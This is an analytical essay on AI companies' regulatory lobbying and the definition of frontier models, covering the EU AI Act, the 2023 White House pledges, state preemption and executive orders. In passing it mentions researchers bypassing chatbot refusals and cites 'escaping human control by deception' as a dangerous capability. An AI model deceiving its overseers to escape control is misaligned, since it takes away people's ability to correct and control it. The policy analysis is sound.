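In June 2022, three OpenAI staff met Commission officials in Brussels, in the company's first recorded meeting with them. According to the Commission's record, the staff wanted the officials to clarify the risk framework and asked how they could help. They were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk, and that more systems would fall into that category by default. An anonymous Commission source said officials got the impression that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared "overregulation". The staff said they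 knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not explicitly ask for lighter rules or, according to the source, describe what good regulation would look like.

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the EU's AI Act. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of what was then its main language model, though it accepted that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had taken a similar position. They wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, not on the often larger companies that had built the underlying systems.

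In June 2023 the European Parliament approved its version of the Act, which still had to go through final negotiations. It was close to OpenAI's requests on three points.

| What OpenAI objected to | Its argument | Parliament's version, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Classing general-purpose systems as high risk by default | The risk came from particular uses, and OpenAI already took steps against misuse | No such wording; a separate and shorter set of duties for foundation models |
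| Classing a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work | OpenAI's models would fall under the label "inadvertently", and duties to label AI content would be enough | Amendment left out |
| Classing all uses in education and employment as high risk | Drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to select from, was not high risk | Exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |

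The duties for foundation models included preventing illegal content, disclosing the use of copyrighted training material and assessing risks. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had supported the late addition of this category. In the white paper, OpenAI had also asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a potentially lengthy official assessment. Granting this request would have saved the company money, but the request is also reasonable, because a slow approval process can keep a system with a known flaw in use.

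In its white paper, OpenAI in effect offered its voluntary precautions as a reason for the law to treat its systems less strictly. It described the measures it already took against misuse, such as banning images of specific individuals, telling users that they were dealing with an AI system, and developing tools to detect AI-generated pictures, and called its approach "industry-leading". It then expressed concern that the proposed language might cover all its general-purpose systems "despite measures such as those previously outlined".

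Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told TIME that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". He said that companies boasted about their safety work but refused when anyone proposed making it the legal minimum. This is a good criticism of the general pattern, but it is not entirely fair to the white paper. OpenAI accepted a legal duty to label AI-generated content, which it said it was already working on. It resisted the high-risk label, whose requirements went well beyond the work it said it was doing.

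OpenAI met European officials again on 31 March 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. A staff member stressed the importance of "learning by operating", OpenAI's term for releasing a model and adjusting it in response to how the public uses it. OpenAI also told the officials that it could adjust a model's instructions to make it refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had shown ways around such refusals. Learning by operating conflicts with any law that requires most checks before release, including the licence that Altman proposed to the Senate six weeks later.

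In May, the month of that testimony, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon backed down, saying that the company had no plans to leave and intended to cooperate. He may simply have been stating a fact, since a company that cannot comply with a law has to withdraw, but the remark also gave European legislators a reason to make the law easier to comply with. Because he withdrew it so quickly, it is weak evidence of a settled strategy.

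OpenAI told TIME that it had provided the white paper at the request of European policymakers and had commented on the draft at that time. A spokesperson said that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities. OpenAI said it supported the EU's aim of making sure that AI tools were safe.

The dates make this reply more credible. OpenAI wrote the white paper about GPT-3, eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, and even in that testimony he said that current models did not need a licensing agency. It could be consistent to want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for a far more powerful successor. The documents therefore don't prove that OpenAI said the opposite in private of what it said in public, but they do show the same preference as his testimony for rules that would bind the company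 later rather than soon. Its European requests concerned products it was already selling, so they are better evidence than the testimony of how it behaved when a law was about to cost it money.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying changed the Act. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the white paper for TIME, said of the company, "They got what they asked for." But by the time of the vote, Microsoft and Google had pressed for similar changes, and ChatGPT had given legislators a reason to rethink how the Act should treat general-purpose systems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove regulatory capture. This uncertainty matters less for the question of motive, since what OpenAI asked for shows what it wanted, whether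 or not the law changed as a result.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can also forestall a law by arguing that nobody knows enough yet to write one. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how technical safety work can support this argument. Its framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about software as a tool for reducing the law's burden on the software's developers. His example was file-sharing networks such as Napster, whose developers tried to design around copyright law.

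Yew and Judge distinguish between avoidance and change. Avoidance means arranging technology so that an existing law does not apply or is harder to enforce. For instance, Google told European officials that prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on training data, or to provide direct access to datasets. Change means influencing future laws. Wu thought of this mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also influence laws. Their examples are evaluations, the open release of models, and alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend.

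Evaluations are the closest of these to the pledges of 2023, which relied heavily on red-teaming. A company points out, correctly, that the science of testing AI models is young, and asks the government to help it mature before writing detailed rules. Meanwhile, the company runs its own tests and makes "if-then" commitments, promising certain precautions if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities. Regulators have to learn much of the subject from the company, and by the time they are ready to write rules, the company's practice is the obvious template.

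Yew and Judge quote two companies taking the first step. In a 2023 response to a government request for comment, OpenAI suggested that officials focus on developing "nascent" methods of evaluating risks and capabilities. The following year Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic about the California bill SB 1047, called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The White House commitments rest on a similar premise. They describe evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry" and leave the design of the tests to the companies.

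The premise was true. Laboratories were still researching standardised tests for dangerous capabilities, as Altman had told the Senate in writing, and a detailed law written at that stage could soon have been out of date. But a company can use this argument indefinitely, because the science will always be better next year. The argument would be more convincing if the company also said what evidence it would accept as sufficient for a law. Amodei's wording leaves room for less prescriptive legislation, so his objection is to the timing and detail of a law rather than to any law at all.

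Around 2018, as scandals hit technology companies and talk of regulation grew, the industry turned the discussion towards voluntary "ethical principles" and technical safeguards against bias. Rodrigo Ochigame, whose research Yew and Judge cite, argues that companies promoted the new field of "ethical AI" partly to keep strict rules away. Yew and Judge think the industry is using the science of AI safety in the same way.

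They describe what safety work can do for a company, not why the company does it. They do not argue that the safety techniques fail to protect people, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. An evaluation can catch a dangerous model and also help its developer argue that no law is needed. Safety research would give the same political advantage to a developer that cared only about that advantage as to one that had never thought about politics, so the advantage alone does not show which kind of developer is doing the research.

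One testable part of the argument is that companies gain influence by supplying regulators with technical knowledge. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the evidence each commenter cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies dominate what regulators know.

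A citation count leaves out what may be a developer's greatest advantage, its ability to describe from experience how its unreleased models behave. It also leaves out private meetings and papers such as those in Brussels, which became public only because a magazine asked for them.

### The promise to give way to regulation

The main evidence that companies were not trying to forestall stricter law is in the White House commitments. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the text describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". A company that wanted a pledge to replace a law would have had little reason to sign one that was openly temporary.

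The White House was blunter in its introduction to the text, calling the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." It wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement, and promised to pursue legislation with both parties. A pledge can forestall a law only if the people who might seek one believe the pledge is enough, and the officials who negotiated this one said on the first day that it was not. They followed it in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

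The clause on duration committed the companies to very little, however. It contains no date, so if Congress never acted, the pledges would continue, which would suit an industry that wanted to avoid a law. It also does not oblige a company to support any bill. A regulation that covers the same issues would end the pledges even if it were less strict. And the introduction, which mentions binding obligations, is the administration's own statement. Large parts of the industry later fought even the narrow SB 1047, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

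Congress passed no law on frontier models while Biden was in office. This is consistent with the pledges having forestalled legislation, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. Congress had never managed to regulate social media either, so it could easily have failed to regulate AI without the pledges.

The forestalling model has a similar weakness when applied to July 2023. The pledges were modest, which the model can explain if the threat of a law was modest too, but it could also have explained strict pledges if the threat was serious. Without an independent estimate of how likely the companies thought a law was, the strength of the pledges cannot confirm that they were meant to forestall one. A better test would be whether companies promised more as a law became more likely and let their promises lapse as it became less likely.

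Lyon, who had helped to develop the forestalling model, argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that some voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out something stronger, in his case a tax on pollution. He studied agreements in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier researchers had instead treated these agreements as a cheap way to preempt conventional regulation.

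On this account, the Biden administration turned to voluntary pledges because it could not count on Congress to pass a law. If so, the companies faced no imminent federal statute and did not need a pledge to forestall one. They must have had another reason to sign, which may have been the good publicity the White House could offer immediately.

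## Wanting clear and uniform rules

AI companies in 2023 had fairly good reasons to be sincere in asking for "clear rules", even though companies in every industry make the same request. A company may want a law even when none is about to pass, because without one it can't be sure what rules it will face in three years. In the meantime, courts and agencies apply older laws to its products in unpredictable ways.

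### Why a known rule can be worth paying for

Frontier developers spend heavily on investments they cannot easily resell or undo. Microsoft built a supercomputer in Iowa solely for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips. If a later law required security measures that the site lacked, Microsoft would have to rebuild part of it.

Business customers also hesitate when it is unclear who is liable for a model's mistakes. If a hospital wants a chatbot to draft letters to patients, its lawyers may advise it to wait until it knows who pays if a letter is wrong. Laws that differ between states add to developers' costs. A developer usually sells one model everywhere, and training another for each state would be expensive, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide while still paying lawyers to compare the other states' rules.

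A hypothetical example shows when a known cost is better than an uncertain one. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre and a model, which together will bring in 150. Legislators may later pass a strict law. Complying would cost 80 if the company learned of the law after building, because it would have to redo finished work, but only 35 if it knew beforehand. Complying with a moderate law known in advance would cost 20.

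| What the company knows when it builds | Its profit |
|---|---|
| No law will ever come | 50 |
| A moderate law applies | 30 |
| A strict law applies | 15 |
| No law yet, with a 50% chance of a strict one later | 10 on average (a gain of 50 or a loss of 30) |
| No law yet, with a 10% chance of a strict one later | 42 on average |

If the chance of a later strict law is 50%, the company expects to pay 40 for it, so it would rather have either law now. If the chance is 10%, it expects to pay only 8 and would rather take the risk. A company that cares only about its average profit would choose the moderate law now over that risk when the chance is above 25%, and would choose even the strict law now when the chance is above about 44%. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 30 might accept either law at lower odds.

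The company could also wait for legislators to decide and then build. With a 50% chance of a strict law, it would make either 50 or 15, an average of 32.5. This is much better than 10, which is why uncertainty holds back investment. But waiting is more profitable only if rivals don't take the market in the meantime, and in 2023 no frontier developer could count on that.

The best outcome for a company that wants certainty is a guarantee that no law will come, which is as certain as a strict law without the compliance costs. The wish for certainty can therefore explain why a company wants the question settled, but not why it would want a demanding rule. A national law that merely stopped states from regulating would provide much of that certainty.

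### What Microsoft and Google asked for in 2023

Microsoft published its proposals on 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman's testimony. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed different rules for three layers of the technology: the applications people use, the models behind them, and the data centres that run the models.

Smith thought existing law was often enough for AI applications. For example, banks may not discriminate when granting mortgages, whether or not they use AI, and he thought regulators mainly needed the expertise to enforce this. He endorsed Altman's call for a new agency to license the most capable models. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test them before release, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

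Smith also went further than Altman had at the hearing by proposing to license the data centres. Their operators would have to meet physical and digital security standards, and might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. AI that controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could step in if the system's own "safety brake" failed.

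These rules would have placed extensive requirements on Microsoft's own cloud business, so it is hard to call them light. It is less clear that they would have given Microsoft certainty. Under a licensing system, a company knows who decides and, once it has a licence, that it may go ahead. But it cannot be sure beforehand that it will get one, and a regulator that sets conditions model by model is less predictable than a fixed standard. A company that wanted only predictability would probably have asked for something simpler.

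In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) welcomed a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, saying that it included many of Microsoft's principles. The paper again asked for safety brakes in critical infrastructure and for developers to know their customers, their cloud provider and the content their systems produce.

Google wanted existing regulators to handle most AI regulation. Its *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published a week before Microsoft's paper, asked governments to require each agency to detail how its existing powers applied to AI. The paper accepted new duties for "high-risk" systems, including documentation and risk assessments by experts, who could be company employees, but it defined risk by use, much as IBM had in its Senate testimony. It also called for proportionate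 penalties and a reasonable chance for companies to correct a breach.

Much of Google's paper concerned legal uncertainty. Google asked governments to clarify who would be liable for misuse of an AI system, from the researchers who created it to the people who used it. It also wanted a legal framework for personal data that models pick up from the open web, and asked countries to use trade agreements to avoid rules that differed between countries.

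The disagreement became plainer in June, when Google answered the Commerce Department's April request for comments on how to hold AI systems to account. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and favoured a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise each sector's regulators. CMSWire reported that Google also warned against new rules that would hinder established products such as Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate. Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’* pointed out a weakness in the plan, which was that NIST has no power to enforce anything.

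Google and Microsoft agreed on how to regulate applications, and Smith quoted Google's paper approvingly on the point. They disagreed about whether the most capable models needed their own regulator. Either approach could have reduced uncertainty. Google's would have kept companies under familiar agencies and laws, though health and financial regulators might have judged the same model's risks differently. Microsoft's would have given developers a single agency to deal with, but nobody knew how that agency would behave. Wanting clear rules fits both proposals, so it cannot explain why the companies differed.

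### The law that already applied

OpenAI faced legal trouble even without an AI law. In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sent it a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and answers. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the agency was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information. News of the inquiry came a week before the companies made their pledges at the White House.

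The law firm Mintz (2023) quoted the two questions in the demand, which were whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy or data security, and whether it had done so relating to risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. A chatbot could harm someone's reputation by inventing a crime and attributing it to them. Nobody had settled how a law written for advertisers and shopkeepers applied to a program that makes things up. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) suggested that the inquiry might clarify this, in which case OpenAI would have learned what the law required from an investigation into whether it had already broken it.

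Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* noted that private claimants had also filed several class actions against the company in the month before the inquiry, over privacy and intellectual property. The copyright claims resembled the worst case in the example above. If a court decided that training on books required the authors' permission, a developer could not simply remove the books from a finished model. It might have to pay damages, train a new model, or both.

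This exposure gave companies a strong reason to want clear law, but it doesn't explain why some of them asked for licensing. A licence to train a powerful model would not have settled the copyright question or prevented a lawsuit over a false accusation. When companies addressed copyright, they wanted a particular outcome. Google asked for rules that allowed "appropriate and fair use" of protected work while leaving publishers some choice and control, and OpenAI asked the federal government in 2025 to preserve its models' ability to learn from such work.

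The same consumer-protection law could apply to the White House pledges, since the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The agency has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions. For example, it could bring a case if a signatory told business customers that outside experts tested every major model before release and then skipped the tests for one.

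The July demand shows how this might start. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' abilities and accuracy, and for everything it had told the public about their limitations and risks. It also wanted any research on how consumers understood the products. OpenAI's public warnings about its technology could now be used as evidence, either in its favor because it had disclosed a risk or against it because it had claimed to control one. Mintz named fines or a consent decree as possible results. A consent decree is a settlement with binding terms, so it can turn a loose promise into a lasting legal duty.

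Even a definite pledge may be hard to use in this way. A promise to protect model weights from theft, for instance, may not affect whether anyone subscribes to a chatbot. The FTC also chooses its cases, and its leadership changes with the president. Still, signing added some legal risk, so a company worried about uncertain liability would have wanted to promise things it was already doing or was sure it could do. Many of the July pledges were of that kind.

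### Strict rules or light ones

A company that mainly wants certainty should accept a fairly strict national law if it overrides differing state laws, while one that mainly wants light rules will seek relief from state laws while accepting few federal rules in return. These motives were hard to tell apart in 2023 because few states had passed AI laws. By 2025 states were actively legislating on AI, and companies began asking for federal preemption.

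OpenAI made its request on 13 March 2025, in a submission to the White House for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. He proposed a "voluntary partnership" through a single "front door" to the federal government (Lehane 2025). Participating companies would share information about their models' risks and capabilities. The government would develop standards for testing frontier models, share intelligence about threats and make it easier for participants to win contracts.

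In exchange, participants would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave California's SB 1047 as an example, although the governor had vetoed that bill the previous September. He called participation "purely voluntary and optional" and proposed no federal duty to replace the state duties he wanted to remove. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

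In terms of the invented example, OpenAI was asking for something close to a guarantee that no law would come. Twenty-two months earlier, Altman had asked Congress for licences that an agency could revoke. Lehane's count also exaggerated the burden, since most state bills never become law, though bills that might pass do create uncertainty. In OpenAI's defence, the new administration was hostile to regulation and would have rejected a request for licensing. But Lehane didn't propose even a modest rule, such as compulsory testing, though he could have.

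TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported that Google, like OpenAI, wanted preemption. Just Security compared submissions from companies, research groups and civil society groups, and found that preemption was a common theme.

The first attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws offered almost no concessions to those laws' defenders. Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes that vote and a later failed attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

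President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law could override state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority.

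The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quoted a social media post in which David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, defended the March plan as a response to "50 different state regulatory regimes". The article listed only four states (California, Colorado, Texas and Utah) that had already set some rules for AI across the private sector. The patchwork Sacks described was therefore partly a forecast, though not an unreasonable one, given how many bills the states were considering.

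On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered AI companies a stricter bargain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI but still let them regulate how it is used. In return, companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and breaches could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the limit on state regulation and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so companies planning data centres would have only a short period of certainty.

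That same month, Google set out how much regulation it would accept. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The organisation would write binding rules and be modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. This was a change from 2023, when Google wanted to leave regulation to existing agencies.

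But the rules would be light at first. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could propose corrections before they finalised their report, and the report would stay confidential. Tests against common standards would begin once those standards existed. Google was thus willing to accept a binding national rule, but in its first years the rule would mostly hold each company to promises it had written itself.

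Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with a promise of "clear rules of the road" for developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal yet, though it might not entirely satisfy either large companies or safety advocates. The bill would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley congressman, as saying that large developers already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. If he is right, they would accept a bill that does more than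 ban state laws. But Liccardo wants the bill to pass, and it is easier to support audits in principle than to support audits every six months backed by heavy fines.

The bill's terms began to shift after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than its own, and that Obernolte had not agreed. Under that version, companies would have to meet a national minimum and could still face different additional requirements in all fifty states. They might oppose it because they want a single rule or because they want a lenient one. Their response to a federal law that matched the strictest state's and overrode all the others would distinguish the two motives much better.

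## Deciding what counts as frontier AI

Any rule for AI developers has to define which models it covers. That definition can matter more to a company than what the rule requires, because even a strict rule doesn't bind a company if it covers none of its models. The definition also determines what a regulator has to know. If a law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, an official can apply it by checking the developer's figures. Applying a law to models that could help someone build a biological weapon requires finding out what each model can do, and in 2023 many of the people who knew how to do that worked for the developers.

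Altman had suggested both kinds of threshold to the Senate in May. The text that the companies signed in July instead compared new models with those already on the market.

### The scope clause of July 2023

The White House's July text limits any pledge that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one would have to beat. Because a model had to be more powerful than every released model, those pledges covered no model that was already released when the companies signed. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

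This limit applied to five of the eight pledges: red-teaming, securing model weights, bounties for finding flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, and public reporting. The other three applied at once, but the two on societal research and society's great challenges were vague, so only the pledge to share information through a forum immediately committed the companies to anything definite.

GPT-4 was probably the most valuable model in the world in July 2023, yet OpenAI's pledge to protect model weights didn't cover it. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to protect GPT-4 anyway, so the gap may have made no practical difference.

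The clause also gives no way to measure whether a model is more powerful "overall". If a company built a model that was far better than GPT-4 at finding software flaws but worse at most other things, the company could argue that the model was out of scope, even though the same text lists that ability among the hazards for testers to look for.

The word "current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each later release. If OpenAI released a successor to GPT-4, and six months later Anthropic released a model better than GPT-4 but slightly worse than the successor, the pledges would cover Anthropic's model under the first reading but not the second. Under the second reading, only the company in the lead would ever have any duties. The models named in the clause favour the first reading, but they are only examples.

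### What changed in September

For the eight companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold so that pledges about particular models applied to any model more powerful overall than the signing company's own best model.

| New release | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Beats every released model | Covered | Covered, unless the company has a stronger one in-house |
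| Beats the company's own best model but not GPT-4 | Not covered | Covered |
| A cheaper, weaker version of the company's best model | Not covered | Not covered |
| First model from a company that had none | Covered only if it beats every released model | Unclear, as there is nothing to compare it with |

The second row matters most to a smaller firm. Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models for businesses, was not competing to build the most powerful model. It could have released one improved model after another without the July wording covering any of them, but the wording it signed covered each model that was more powerful than its own previous best.

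The two versions give nearly the same result for a company whose own best model is the industry's best, but they differ for a company that is behind. If the July signatories remained under their original text, Amazon could have released an improved Titan that was still weaker than GPT-4 without having to test or report on it, while Cohere would have had to do both for a model of the same strength. That difference would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

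Other changes made the wider scope easier to accept. The September text says companies will manage risks according to each system's capabilities, so Cohere could have decided that a modest model needed only limited testing. Wang and colleagues instead recommend separate commitments for different parts of the industry, since it makes little sense to ask a company that largely doesn't develop models for strong security around model weights.

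### Two definitions of a frontier model

When four of the July signatories announced the Frontier Model Forum, they required a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models, a test similar to the scope clause. They presumably meant models at or beyond the current best. Taken literally, the test excludes every model, because a model can't exceed the existing models once it is one of them. The founders can't have meant that, since their announcement, as published by Anthropic (2023), opens membership only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models.

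Anderljung and colleagues instead defined frontier AI as any foundation model that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They gave four examples: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The definition includes models that only might have such capabilities because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They thought no model then in use appeared to have these capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

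Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. None listed Anthropic or Meta. Most of the rest came from universities and think tanks, and two came from a law firm. Company staff had more weight than their share of the full author list would indicate, since they made up three of the six lead authors.

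The paper acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a law. Like Altman's capability threshold, the definition depended on dangerous capabilities, which nobody could reliably predict before training. The paper discussed two substitutes but did not settle on either.

One was a compute threshold, for which they suggested 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A company that can afford that much computation can also afford to comply. Like Altman, they saw that the threshold might have to fall as training methods improved, and suggested a formula for lowering it. They also noticed a loophole, since one developer could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it further.

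The other substitute would regulate only models more capable than any that developers had shown to be safe. The July scope clause is similar, but its baseline is released models, whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe. The difference was small in 2023, if the paper was right about the models of the time. It could become serious if the frontier moves. Once one company had released a model that could help make a pathogen, a rival could release an equally dangerous one and say it was no more powerful than what was already available.

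### The executive order's threshold

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), used both danger and computation as criteria. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three of its examples match those in *Frontier AI Regulation*, partly word for word, though the order left out the paper's example of disinformation. Anderljung and colleagues had written of models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's wording was "through means of deception or obfuscation".

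Developers of such models had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming. The order told the Commerce Department to decide which models met the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the paper. The paper had described this as perhaps more than any developer had yet used, and had estimated that the computation alone would cost nearly $100 million or more. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

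Existing products again fell below the threshold, but in other ways the order suited the companies less well than the July pledges. Its fixed threshold applied to every company that crossed it, not just the first. A company also couldn't avoid the label by adding safeguards against misuse, such as training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* had left such specialised models to other rules.

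President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" but did not define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency would then decide which models qualified, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

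The 2026 order moved the judgement of what counts as frontier AI from the companies to an intelligence agency. Any definition based on capability requires expertise, and the order at least gave the government a reason to develop its own. The review would give officials up to 30 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, but companies could refuse it. The Congressional Research Service warned that leading developers might decline to take part or that agencies might set the criteria too narrowly.

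### The charge against the companies

Between July and October 2023, two documents written or signed by AI companies, a paper partly written by their staff and a presidential order all set the threshold for the models they covered just above the products then on sale. Critics have reason to find this suspicious. The companies got credit for accepting restraint, while the models that earned their revenue faced few or no new duties. The word "frontier" also drew attention to weapons and loss of control, and away from things chatbots were already doing, such as inventing accusations against real people. OpenAI had asked for similar treatment in Europe, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system.

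One reply is that if the worst risks come from abilities that no model has yet, rules against them have to cover future models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that some abilities had appeared quite suddenly as models grew (though other researchers disputed this), and that stolen or published weights are almost impossible to recall. On this view, it made sense to concentrate on the next large models and leave the faults of existing ones to ordinary law.

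A high threshold also spares small developers. The paper proposed a clear exemption for models trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations, so that universities and small firms would know they were not covered. A narrow definition can still cover the companies that matter, which is why CNAS thought the July pledges were meaningful even though few companies had signed them.

This reply is fairly persuasive for red-teaming, which is meant to find new dangers before release, but hardly persuasive for marking images. A faked photograph of a politician does the same damage whether a new or an old model made it, and DALL-E 2 could already make convincing pictures. If the aim was to help people recognise AI-generated images, there was no obvious reason to exempt the generators they were already using. Adding marks to an existing product would have taken work, but the pledge could have allowed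 time for it.

The paper raises another problem for the scope clause. It explains that a model can become more capable after release, when users connect it to other software or train it further on their own data. It therefore suggested that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment of their released models every three months or so. It also said that its basic standards, including risk assessment and outside scrutiny, would probably suit the models of 2023. The July pledges promised nothing of this kind for GPT-4, so the paper, which had four OpenAI authors, went further than the commitments OpenAI signed the same month.

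Some critics of the executive order blamed its contents on RAND, a think tank. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, alleging that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially the section that contains the reporting duties. He also alleged that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is a hostile source, but it includes a RAND spokesperson's description of the organisation's part as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which summarises a Politico investigation, stressed RAND's money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to technology billionaires. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists a gift of $10.5 million in October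 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

Even if all of this is right, it shows the influence of a think tank and perhaps its funder, not of OpenAI or Google. Matheny had publicly called for licences, a stricter rule than the one in the order. The reporting duty also fell on the established companies that the letter says it protected, since hardly anyone else could afford a training run that large.

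### Influence or expertise

The match between the paper and the order suggests that some of the order's wording came from the paper. It doesn't show that the advice was bad or self-serving, because companies that understand the technology will often be right about it, and governments will often follow good advice.

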